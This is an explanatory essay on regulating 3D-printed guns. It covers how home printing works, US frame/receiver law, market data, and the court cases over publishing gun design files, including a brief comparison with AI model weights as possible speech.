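# Safeguards on home fabrication machines: what 3D-printed guns show about AI-enabled manufacturing

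## How a home printer makes a gun part, and where it could be stopped

A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital file by laying down material, usually melted plastic, one thin layer at a time. Home printers that make toys, replacement parts and household fittings can also make the part of a gun that American law regulates. A ghost gun is a privately made firearm without a serial number. Its maker may print it, cut it on a milling machine or assemble it from a kit. Police cannot trace it to a buyer because it has no serial number.

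Governments have tried to stop printed guns by targeting the people who publish the files, the companies that sell kits and the people who make the guns. In 2026, legislators in New York and California turned to the printer itself. Lieb (2026) wrote in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, an Associated Press report, that this approach is new because it applies to the equipment and not to the person using it. A home printer is a cheap machine that can make many harmless things and a few dangerous ones, and artificial intelligence (AI) is reducing the skill needed to design an object and run the machine. What has worked or failed against printed guns is therefore some evidence about how to govern more capable machines.

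### From design file to object

Every print starts with a design file. A designer draws the object in computer-aided design (CAD) software and exports its shape as a file, often in a format called STL. The printer's owner opens the file in a slicer, a program that cuts the shape into horizontal layers and works out the print head's path through each one. The slicer produces G-code, a list of instructions for movement, temperature and the flow of plastic. The G-code travels to the printer by cable, over the home network or through a cloud service, and the printer's internal software, called firmware, carries it out. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report from the American gun-control group Everytown, points out that a gun part goes through the same steps as a figurine.

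Different people control different steps. The designer decides what to draw and whether to share it. A website's operator decides which files to host, and the large sites host many. MakerWorld, the model library of the Chinese printer maker Bambu Lab, holds nearly three million models, according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社. The slicer's developer decides what the program will accept, and the printer's manufacturer decides what the firmware will run.

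One company can hold several of these positions. Bambu Lab runs a library, a slicer, a cloud service and the firmware of its own machines. Together with Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic, it accounted for 88 percent of shipments of printers under $2,500 in the first quarter of 2026, according to CONTEXT's market-research release *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026). To change how new home printers behave, a regulator would need to persuade or compel only a handful of firms, nearly all of them Chinese. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) put the Chinese share of entry-level shipments in 2025 above 90 percent. The owner comes last in the sequence and has the most freedom, because they physically have the machine and can often choose the software that runs it.

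Gun parts are also easier to recognize at some steps than at others. A design file contains the whole shape, which software can compare with known gun parts. G-code contains the printer's movements, so software has to reconstruct the shape from them before making that comparison. Neither file contains the object's purpose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the state's printer bill, defines a detection algorithm as software that checks whether a file would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. It defines blocking technology as the measures that keep a printer from starting a job until the algorithm has cleared the file.

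### Why American law regulates the frame

The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered every part of a gun. Congress found it impractical to treat each small component as a weapon, so the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers only one of a gun's ordinary parts, the "frame or receiver". *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), a proposed rule from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), recounts this history and describes the frame or receiver as the primary structural component, to which the firing parts attach. This part is called a frame on a handgun and a receiver on a rifle or shotgun.

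Regulating one part per gun makes practical sense. A licensed manufacturer or importer must put a serial number on that part and keep records of where it went, and a licensed dealer must run a background check on the buyer, even if the frame is sold on its own. Police who recover the gun can use the number to find who made and bought it. Federal law requires none of this for barrels, slides or triggers.

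The arrangement assumed that individuals could not readily make their own guns. The Supreme Court majority noted in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) that in 1968 equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns reliably, and that 3D printing and reinforced polymers have since changed that. The frame suits plastic because it holds the other parts in place while the barrel and the slide or bolt contain most of the force of the shot. Factories have sold pistols with polymer frames since the 1980s. A home printer that works only in plastic can therefore make the one part that federal law tracks. It cannot make the metal parts well, but an American can order those without a background check. Ammunition also has to come from elsewhere.

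ATF's older regulation defined a frame or receiver as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism together, but most modern guns have no such part. Some courts read the words literally, and ATF warned that on this reading as many as 90 percent of the guns in the country might have no regulated frame. The final rule, ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), instead defines it as a single part that houses one specified firing component. The rule doesn't count raw materials such as liquid polymers and unformed blocks of metal as frames, so a spool of printer plastic remains an ordinary purchase. Federal law also doesn't require a person who makes a gun for personal use to put a serial number on it. About a third of the states ban or regulate such guns, according to Lieb.

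### What people make at home

Home-made guns differ mainly in how much of the gun is printed. According to Everytown, the most common printed gun in the United States has a printed frame and factory-made parts for the rest. A fully printed gun is plastic except for a few minor pieces. Hybrids fall between these two types. Their builders print most of the gun and finish it with general hardware that no country regulates as gun parts. Hybrids matter most where barrels and slides are also hard to buy, as in much of Europe.

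A kit gun doesn't require a printer, because the buyer receives an unfinished frame, often with the other parts, and completes it at home. The Supreme Court described an ATF test in which a person who had never encountered the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes. The court held in March 2025 that the Gun Control Act of 1968 allows ATF to regulate at least some kits and some unfinished frames as firearms.

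A machine gun conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. Normally, such a gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Conversion devices are illegal under federal law, but people print them anyway. They also print silencers, which the 1968 act counts as firearms.

These differences determine what each control can cover. A rule about kits doesn't apply to printed frames, and a check inside the printer can't stop someone from using a kit. Background checks on barrels would cover the gun with a printed frame but not the hybrid. A conversion device requires only a suitable gun, which its user may have bought legally from a shop.

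### From the Liberator to semi-automatic designs

In 2013 Cody Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, published files for the Liberator, the first fully 3D-printed gun. The federal government soon made the group take the files down, which led to years of litigation. The Liberator fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. Even Everytown, a gun-control group, regards it as more a theoretical threat than a practical one.

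Later designs improved partly because designers gave up on the all-plastic gun. Everytown cites a 2023 study by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who documented more than 1,000 distinct designs on the open web. In 2013, fully printed guns outnumbered other kinds. Publication slowed in 2017 and 2018, picked up in 2019 and rose steeply in 2021 and 2022, with a clear shift toward hybrids and printed frames. Online groups tested and corrected one another's designs, which by the 2020s included semi-automatic guns that resemble factory models. The killing of Brian Thompson, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, brought such weapons to wide public attention in December 2024. Police say the killer probably used a 3D-printed gun.

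Everytown sponsors the California printer bill, so it has a stake in this debate. The count of designs comes from a forensic-science journal and does not depend on the group's policy views, though it measures files, not guns. Everytown also reports that the printing of frames accelerated as regulation made kits harder to buy. If that is right, regulating kits has already moved some makers to printing.

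### Prices and numbers

Home printers have become easier for unskilled buyers to use since about 2020, while the lowest prices have changed less. Current machines level their own print beds and detect failed prints. Everytown, citing a 2020 study of home-made arms, puts reliable entry-level machines at as little as $250. In August 2026 the best-selling model in Creality's official store on the Chinese shopping site JD cost 1,899 yuan (about $275), which 财联社 noted is less than most smartphones. Creality's average selling price, however, rose from $189 in 2022 to $349 in 2025 as competition shifted from low prices to performance and ease of use, according to KrASIA's *Creality’s Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat*.

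China alone exported 5.03 million 3D printers in 2025, the great majority of them desktop machines, up from roughly 535,000 in 2017, according to the customs data in *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*. It exported another 3.62 million in the first half of 2026. Lieb's estimate of over 3 million printers now in existence worldwide is therefore far too low. That estimate, and Lieb's figure of about 30,000 for 2012, came from Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing. Tom's Hardware, citing CONTEXT, reported an independent count of the same order as the export data, with more than one million entry-level machines shipped in the first quarter of 2025.

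The best available estimate of how many consumer printers people own comes from China Insights Consultancy, whose figures Creality used in its application to list shares in Hong Kong. The trade site 3D Printing Industry reported them as 15.8 million printers in 2024, with a forecast of 40.4 million for 2029. The consultancy seems to have reached the 2024 figure by counting every printer shipped from 2020 to 2024 as still owned, and none from before. Creality shipped 4.4 million printers in those years, or 27.9 percent of all shipments, which implies a total of 15.8 million shipped. Adding China's exports since then gives roughly 24 million by mid-2026. Some of those machines have surely broken, and others are in print farms, workshops that run many consumer printers at once. China's farms alone hold about 300,000.

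China exported about 1.95 million 3D printers to the United States in 2025 alone, roughly one for every 70 American households.

The requirements in New York and California would not start until 2029 at the earliest. The consultancy forecasts that some 40 million consumer printers will exist by then, most of them sold before any such requirement applied. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the June 2026 version of the California bill also exempts private resale of any printer first bought before the state publishes its list of compliant models.

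### One machine, many products

In general-purpose fabrication, what a machine makes depends only on the instructions it receives, within limits of size and material. A mould for a pistol frame can make nothing else, so anyone who sells or finds one can tell what it is for. But a printer is physically the same whether it has made a pistol frame or a lampshade. Computer-controlled milling machines, which cut shapes out of metal, wood or plastic, are also general-purpose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes them as working solely from programmed instructions, without a human operator.

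Legislators cannot distinguish a gun-making printer from any other by its hardware alone. Existing California law therefore defines a "firearm manufacturing machine" by how a company markets or sells the machine and by the use it is reasonably designed or intended for. The category covers both printers and milling machines.

Gun laws have long relied on few people having the machines and skill to make guns. Cheap printers have largely removed the machine barrier for plastic parts. The skill barrier is shrinking as ready-made files, self-adjusting machines and AI design tools take over work that used to require training. The table lists the points where a government can step in, and what to ask about each if the machine is common and the skill comes from software.

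| Control point | Who controls it | What a government can do | Does it still work when machines are common and software supplies the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers and the developers of design software | Restrict who may create gun files or what design tools will produce | Can a restriction hold if software can draw a new part on request? |
| Publication | Websites and the people who post files | Order removal, or allow lawsuits against distributors | Does removal matter if copies survive or users can generate their own? |
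| Print job | Slicer developers and cloud services | Require a detection algorithm to check each file | Can the algorithm recognise a part that nobody has catalogued? |
| Machine | Printer manufacturers, then owners | Require blocking technology in new printers | Does the rule reach the installed base and machines that owners have altered? |
| Parts and materials | Makers of barrels, slides and ammunition | Extend serial numbers and background checks beyond the frame | Which parts will home machines still be unable to make? |
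| Seller | Dealers in kits, parts and printers | Require licences and checks, and limit marketing | Can a seller spot a dangerous buyer when ordinary households buy the same machine? |
| Maker | The person who runs the machine | Require a licence or serial number, or ban home manufacture | Can police find makers who need no training and buy nothing unusual? |

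## The court cases over publishing gun files

American governments first tried to stop printed guns by keeping people from publishing the files. The lawsuits began in 2015, and no appeals court has yet decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers a file that a printer can turn into a gun. Judges have instead ruled on the harm an injunction might do, on administrative procedure, on which court should hear the case and on how much detail a complaint needs. Nearly all of these cases involve Defense Distributed, the Texas company that published the Liberator files in 2013.

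### The export order of 2013

In May 2013, within days of the Liberator's release, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down while officials decided whether export law covered them. The department relied on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export a listed weapon or technical data about one. Officials reasoned that posting a file on an open website makes it available to foreigners and so exports it. On that theory, an American would need the government's permission to share a gun file online, even if it was meant only for other Americans.

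Defense Distributed complied. In 2015 it and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the department and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let Defense Distributed publish the files while the case continued. A district judge in Texas refused. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal two to one.

The majority compared the harm that a mistake in either direction would do, without deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech. If the court wrongly refused the injunction, the plaintiffs would have to wait until they won the case to publish, but if it wrongly granted one, copies would spread abroad and the government could never get them back. The majority thought the public interest in national defence justified the wait.

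Judge Edith Jones dissented. She regarded the order as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has published it, and objected that her colleagues had left it in place without examining whether it was constitutional. She also doubted that the export regulations covered domestic posting on the internet. The full Fifth Circuit later declined to rehear the case, and Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that sided with the plaintiffs, quotes her as saying that the ruling permitted "perhaps the most egregious deprivation of First Amendment rights possible". Cato itself objected that the panel had changed the test for an injunction, which normally requires a court to consider who is likely to win.

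The dissenters had a good point about how long the plaintiffs' loss would last. The majority treated it as temporary, but the order had kept the company from publishing for five years by the time the government stopped defending it. The majority was right, however, that nobody can recall a published file.

### The settlement and the states' suit

In the summer of 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the company post its files. The Justice Department had recommended the settlement because it expected to lose the free-speech argument in court. A State Department spokesman later acknowledged this, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal. So the government's lawyers thought the export theory was weak, though no court ever tested that view.

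A group of state attorneys general then sued the federal government in Seattle to block the settlement. One of Defense Distributed's lawyers recalled on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that he argued four motions for temporary restraining orders in four courts over five days and won the first three. The Seattle court then blocked the settlement nationwide, but by then people had downloaded the files thousands of times.

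Judge Robert Lasnik turned the emergency order into a preliminary injunction on 27 August 2018. He accepted that the injunction burdened the company's speech but found this burden "dwarfed by the irreparable harms the States are likely to suffer", as Fortune (2018) reported. The Fifth Circuit had weighed the harms in much the same way two years earlier. The states argued that the State Department had lifted its controls without following the procedures Congress requires, a claim that had little to do with speech. Lasnik ruled for them on that ground in November 2019.

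The administration then tried to reach the same result by regulation. In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments published rules that moved most non-military guns, and the technical data about them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's generally looser export controls. The states sued again, and another Seattle judge blocked the transfer for gun files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, lifted that injunction by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions about which items belong on the export lists, so the court could not consider whether the two departments had justified the change.

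Commerce kept some control over the files. Its regulations generally exempt published information, but the 2020 rule does not exempt files posted online for producing a gun, or its frame or receiver, if they are in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. Anyone who wants to post such a file where foreigners can download it needs an export licence. The same information in a printed book stays exempt. The rule gives G-code and AMF as examples of ready formats. AMF describes an object's shape, much as STL does, and an AMF file has to go through a slicer before a printer can use it, so "ready" seems to cover at least some design files as well as finished machine instructions.

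Export law does not restrict what Americans share with each other inside the country, as long as foreigners cannot get it too. A state that wanted to prevent domestic sharing had to pass its own law.

### New Jersey's letter and its statute

New Jersey acted against Defense Distributed before the export dispute was over. In July 2018 the state's attorney general gave the company until 1 August to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by New Jersey residents. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the appeals ruling that later decided the New Jersey dispute, that the attorney general threatened to sue for public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files down by 31 July. From August to November it sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards.

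In November 2018 New Jersey's legislature created two crimes. One is using a 3D printer to make a gun, receiver, magazine or gun component without being a registered or licensed manufacturer. The other is distributing, to anyone in New Jersey who is not such a manufacturer, a design file or other digital model that "may be used to program" a printer to make one of those things. Both are second-degree crimes. "Distribute" covers sales, gifts, loans, display and advertising.

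This law goes further than the federal export rule. It covers magazines and components as well as frames, and it applies to files shared between two people in New Jersey. An early motion challenging the law, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Ban on Distributing "Digital Instructions" for 3D Printing*, relied on the First Amendment, constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce, and Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

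Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, argues that the state was targeting one publisher. According to the petition, the attorney general urged the company's internet providers to drop it, and at the signing ceremony he named Cody Wilson and warned, "we will come after you." The state's motive could matter a great deal in a First Amendment case, since courts are especially suspicious of laws that single out a speaker or a message. No court has addressed the state's motive in this case.

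Defense Distributed resumed distributing gun files online in 2020, this time screening recipients. It refuses people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

### Two appeals courts and one lawsuit

The company sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas in July 2018, and the two sides spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. The Texas judge dismissed it in January 2019, holding that he had no jurisdiction over a New Jersey official. The plaintiffs appealed and also filed a second suit in New Jersey. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit revived the Texas suit because the attorney general had deliberately directed his enforcement at a Texas publisher.

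The plaintiffs then added the State Department as a defendant. In April 2021 the Texas judge separated the claims against New Jersey and transferred them there. The plaintiffs appealed the next day but did not ask him to pause the transfer, and the New Jersey court merged the transferred claims with the suit it already had. A year later a divided Fifth Circuit held that the transfer had been an abuse of discretion. It acknowledged that it could no longer order the case back, so it directed the Texas judge to ask the New Jersey court to return it.

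The New Jersey court refused the request. It refused again after Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit wrote that he knew of no district court that had ever denied such a request, and a third time after a new judge took over the case. In December 2022 the Fifth Circuit conceded that it could "do no more."

The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, sided with the New Jersey court in 2026. Krause reasoned that a request from one court to another is a matter of courtesy and does not bind the judge who receives it. The plaintiffs had cared where the case was heard because each appeals court sets the law for its own region where the Supreme Court has not ruled, and the Fifth Circuit had already ruled for them twice on procedure.

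### What the Third Circuit decided about code

On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit rejected all the plaintiffs' claims. They had argued that the New Jersey statute violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms, but Krause held that they lacked standing to make this argument because nobody in the case claimed to have tried to print a gun and been unable to. They had also argued that the phrase "may be used" is too vague for a criminal law, since a file that one programmer can use may be worthless to another. Krause answered that the test is whether the file itself can program a printer to make a gun part, which a jury can decide on the evidence.

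Her First Amendment analysis depends on a distinction between coverage and protection. If the amendment covers an activity, the government has to justify restricting it, and the activity is protected only if that justification fails. A free-speech case can be lost at either stage, and Defense Distributed lost at the coverage stage.

The court held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that judges cannot assume it does, because all code does something. Whoever claims coverage must show that the particular use that a law burdens expresses or communicates ideas. Code that is purely functional, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets none. To tell the difference, a court considers:

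- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code, which people can read, or object code, which is meant for machines
- how the person who writes or uses the code interacts with it
- who is communicating through the code, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or do both
- what the code communicates, if anything

Krause defended this approach with examples from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank would teach an onlooker how to do it, and kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of kicking shins, but nobody has a free-speech right to do either. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they contain information. Courts have treated a book about mushrooms, by contrast, as expression.

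The plaintiffs' complaint gave her few facts to apply the factors to. It listed file formats without identifying which ones were CAD files and which were ready for a machine. It mentioned files "concerning" the Liberator without explaining what was in them. As she pointed out, such a file might contain a history of the gun, which New Jersey's statute does not restrict. On expression, the plaintiffs had alleged only in general terms that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The district judge had told them what detail he needed and offered them a chance to add it. They declined, so the Third Circuit upheld a dismissal that prevents them from filing the same claims again.

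The court did not decide whether the First Amendment covers CAD files, and it acknowledged that they may not fit the distinction between source and object code. It also did not decide how strong a justification New Jersey would need if the files were covered, whether the statute targets speech for its content, or whether the statute is a prior restraint.

Everytown Law, the litigation arm of the gun-control group, supported New Jersey in the case. In the title of its commentary, it claims that the court found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the distribution of these files, which is more than the court held. On the other side, the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the defeat largely to "legal technicalities". Cody Wilson told Courthouse News that the company had described its files and that the ruling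 was "a purposeful evasion of the question". That is hard to accept, because the plaintiffs turned down an invitation to describe the files further. They seem to have wanted a ruling that all code is speech, and a detailed account of each file would have let the court avoid issuing one.

### The older cases on code as speech

Lawyers who argue that code is speech usually rely on three appeals court decisions from around 2000, which are less consistent than their reputation suggests. Two concerned encryption software, whose export the government restricted at the time. In the third case, film studios sued over a program that unlocked DVDs.

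In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of his encryption algorithm without first getting a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and review one another's work. The dissenting judge called such code "a building tool" whose purpose was to encrypt messages. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, which then became moot.

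*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved another professor and the same export rules, but the Sixth Circuit went further. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it did not ask how readers would use this professor's code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They would consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government could justify its rule. For that step they chose intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to. They sent the case back for a lower court to apply that test.

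In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated code differently depending on who receives the communication. A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, while a program's communication with its user may or may not be. When one programmer communicates with another through code, the First Amendment applies, even if the code is machine-readable. The court still ruled against the defendant. It upheld the law against distributing the DVD program because the law restricted the program's ability to unlock discs, which was not speech. The court added that the need for a brief human action to start the program did not make its function any more like speech.

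The Third Circuit explicitly rejected *Junger*. Krause argued that the comparison with music fails because playing and composing music are always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something. Defense Distributed presents this as a disagreement about when to consider a program's function. Judges in the Sixth Circuit consider it after accepting that the program is speech, while those in the Third Circuit consider it first and can end the case on that basis, before the state has to justify its restriction.

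That conflict is real, but the petitioners exaggerate it when they describe a "broader consensus" against the Third Circuit. They cite *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), where the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. wrote that the other circuits agreed. But the government had conceded in *Green* that writing code is speech, and the judges said they had "no need to address that question" (reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy). *Corley* supports the petitioners on communication between programmers but supports New Jersey on commands to a machine. That leaves *Junger* as the only binding decision that squarely conflicts with the Third Circuit's, and it concerned source code, not the shape of an object.

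### A second publisher tries in Florida

Another court soon had a chance to use the new test in a dispute between California and CTRLPEW, a Florida company that publishes and links to gun designs. California sued CTRLPEW in state court on 6 February 2026 under a civil law on gun files, and CTRLPEW sued California's attorney general in federal court five days later. The company says its guides, photographs and design files are "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

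The federal judge in Florida ruled in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* on 27 February. According to Defense Distributed, the judge found the Third Circuit's reasoning persuasive and adopted its factors. The company says the judge denied temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts for the court to apply those factors. Florida is outside the Third Circuit, so the judge did not have to follow its approach.

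CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 May, contains much of the detail that Defense Distributed left out. The plaintiffs say that their STL and STEP files are "digital sculptures" that people rotate on screen, search for hidden jokes and compare, and that the files contain no G-code, printer settings or other machine instructions. One model, of a pistol frame, satirizes Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, with a cartoon portrait and the words "Cereal Number 1". To print anything, the plaintiffs argue, a person must create a new file with separate software and choose the material, orientation, temperature and much else.

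The same complaint shows why California is worried about the files. One plaintiff owns a home-made gun whose grip has broken three times. He says that to make it work again he needs a reinforced model, which the designer has finished but not released. His claim helps the plaintiffs on the Second Amendment, because the Third Circuit had faulted Defense Distributed for not naming anyone the law had stopped from making a gun. But it makes the sculpture argument harder to believe, at least for that model. The plaintiffs also acknowledge that some of their publications include recommended settings and assembly instructions.

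The case raises a question about territory as well as expression. The designer works in Florida and says he has stopped publishing new gun-related work because of California's suit, which could bring penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The plaintiffs object to California penalising a Floridian because Californians can open his website, but not to it punishing people who make or distribute guns within its borders.

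### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 April 2026, the full Third Circuit declined to rehear the New Jersey case. Knapp (2026) noted that the February ruling would stand unless the Supreme Court took the case. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation petitioned the Court on 10 August. They asked it to decide whether the New Jersey judge could keep a case that the Fifth Circuit wanted back, and whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, without further proof that the code is expressive. That month, in a dispute with the federal government, a judge permanently barred the enforcement of parts of the federal ghost gun rule against the company and the foundation's members, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reported.

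New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition. The Supreme Court asked for a response anyway on 24 September, according to its docket for case No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court does not normally grant a petition without a response, so the request means that at least one justice wanted to keep open the possibility of granting it. Most petitions fail even after such a request. New Jersey filed its brief on 25 November, and by 2 December the Court had not set a new date to consider the case. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026) summarises the gun cases scheduled for the justices' private conferences on 11 December and 8 January, and none resembles this one.

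The thin complaint may be the petition's biggest problem. Defense Distributed calls the case unusually well suited to settling the law on code because no facts are in dispute. But besides finding fault with the complaint on expression, the Third Circuit found that the plaintiffs never showed which of their files New Jersey's statute restricts. A justice who prefers *Junger* might still doubt that these plaintiffs would win under it. The Court could also take up only the venue question, and a win for the plaintiffs on that question would probably send the case back to Texas with the speech question still open.

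### Does a printable file communicate ideas?

The case for First Amendment coverage is strongest for the design file. An STL file can show another designer how parts fit together, where the material is thick and what changed from an earlier version. Defense Distributed compares code with threats and incitement, which can also cause harm. Courts accept that threats and incitement are speech, then ask when the government may punish them. The petitioners want courts to follow the same order for code, and they warn that the Third Circuit's test requires plaintiffs to write an expert technical account before they have gathered any evidence.

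New Jersey's side can answer that most people who download the file of a working pistol frame presumably want the frame, and that the statute punishes distribution because of what a printer can do with the file. A law against publishing criticism of gun control would be quite different. New Jersey also does not forbid anyone to discuss, photograph or write a history of printed guns, and Krause noted that the statute does not restrict files about federal gun law.

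The publishers reply that their files "do not self-execute". This is true, but it becomes less persuasive as printing gets easier. CTRLPEW lists human choices such as orientation, supports and temperature, but slicers increasingly make these by default. If a person only has to press a button, the situation resembles *Corley*, where a brief human action did not turn a program's function into speech.

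G-code has a much weaker claim to protection as speech than the design file does, because it contains little except movements and settings for a machine. A state could therefore restrict only G-code with less constitutional risk, but the law would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with the design file can produce the G-code at home with a slicer. To have an effect, the law must cover the design file, which has the strongest claim to protection.

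A court with a full description of the files would probably find that at least some of them communicate enough for the First Amendment to cover them. The publishers might still lose, because a court can treat code as speech and still uphold a law aimed at what the code does, as happened in *Corley*. The outcome could depend on whether judges think New Jersey is regulating a file's function, which would bring intermediate scrutiny, or its subject, which usually brings strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and few laws survive that test.

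### What the rule would mean for other software

The Third Circuit worried about the consequences of treating all code as speech. Judge Krause cited destructive viruses, ransomware and products whose defective code causes damage. If the First Amendment covered every program, a developer could raise a free-speech defence to almost any safety rule for software. Many of those rules would survive, but the government would have to defend each one in court.

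Her test also burdens harmless software, because a company that wants to resist a restriction on its code must now show that the code expresses something. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, but that the result would depend on how expressive judges find the code. The professor in *Bernstein* could probably meet that standard, since he had evidence that cryptographers used source code to communicate, but a programmer who publishes a useful privacy tool without comment might find it harder.

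None of these rulings dealt with the weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The question could arise if a government restricted the publication of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The Third Circuit's factors suggest roughly these answers for gun files and for weights.

| Factor | Design file | G-code | AI model weights |
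|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | A shape that people can view on a screen | Machine movements that people can read but seldom do | Numbers that people cannot read as text |
| Use | Viewing, editing and printing | Running a machine | Running, adapting and studying the model |
| Who communicates with whom | One designer with another, or a designer with a machine | Mostly software with a machine | One developer with another, or a developer with a computer |
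| Purpose | Usually to make an object, sometimes also to make a point | To make an object | Usually to perform tasks, sometimes to support research |
| What it communicates | Geometry, engineering choices and sometimes satire | Little beyond the steps of manufacture | Uncertain, because researchers must analyse the numbers to learn anything from them |

Weights resemble object code more than source code, so a publisher in the Third Circuit would need to show that people use them to exchange ideas. A research group that releases a model for others to examine would have a better argument than a company that releases one only as a product. *Junger* would not clearly help either of them, because the Sixth Circuit was describing a language that programmers write and read. *Corley* might help, because the Second Circuit accepted that even machine-readable code can convey information from one programmer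 to another. A court could also find that a model's answers are speech without deciding whether its weights are.

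## What happened to the files after they were banned

People downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in the two days before Defense Distributed obeyed the State Department's order in May 2013. Some of them soon put copies on file-sharing networks, where neither the company nor the department could take them down. The order stopped Defense Distributed from publishing the files for five years, but anyone who wanted them could still find them. The Seattle injunction in 2018 also came after thousands of downloads.

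Since 2013, governments have failed to remove designs for 3D-printed guns from circulation by banning their publication. A ban might still make a design harder to find for someone with only a passing interest, such as a curious teenager. That is now the better argument for a ban, but hardly anyone has measured the effect.

### From one publisher to many designers

In 2013 the State Department had only one company to write to, but ten years later it would have had to write to many. The 2023 study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, which counted more than 1,000 designs, found them in 2,100 places on the open web, according to Everytown. Some were on mainstream services for storing documents and sharing software. The study's data end in April 2023, before California had a law on gun files.

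The designers behind this growth call their field GunCAD. They announce new work on ordinary social media, and a more committed group meets in chat apps. Most use pseudonyms. They cannot know whether a file goes to a hobbyist, a child or someone with a felony conviction, and some do not mind. Everytown reproduces posts in which designers recognize their own frame designs in police photographs of seized guns and congratulate themselves.

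These groups are dispersed, but at least one is well organised. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in February 2026 against CTRLPEW, a related foundation and three men, describes a group with a president, a treasurer and a formal release process. Volunteers test draft designs in a beta programme. The leadership then approves one final package, usually with instructions, so that it will "live forever" and people outside the group can build from it successfully.

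Jacob Duygu, the German founder of an influential network, released a popular hybrid gun design for people in countries where gun parts are hard to buy. He died in 2021, shortly after a police raid, but a California official could still download the design in January 2026.

Lawsuits don't remove old packages from circulation, but a government could still disrupt the work of testing new designs and repairing faults in existing ones. Novices depend on that work more than experts do. If a government stopped the most careful publishers, existing designs would remain available, but better ones would appear more slowly.

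Accounts differ on how dangerous the audience is. Everytown stresses the extremists, citing research by Rajan Basra, who found that Duygu condemned racism in public while posting racist and misogynistic messages anonymously. In its Florida suit, CTRLPEW presents a licensed gun manufacturer that uses the site for prototypes and customer work, and a reader who mainly collects the designs as art. There is no reason to doubt that both kinds of user exist, but nobody knows the proportions, and download counts do not help much. One popular site claims more than 15,000 downloads for a semi-automatic pistol and more than 11,000 for a machine gun conversion device, but those figures are self-reported, and people who download a file may never make the weapon or device.

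### State laws from 2023 to 2026

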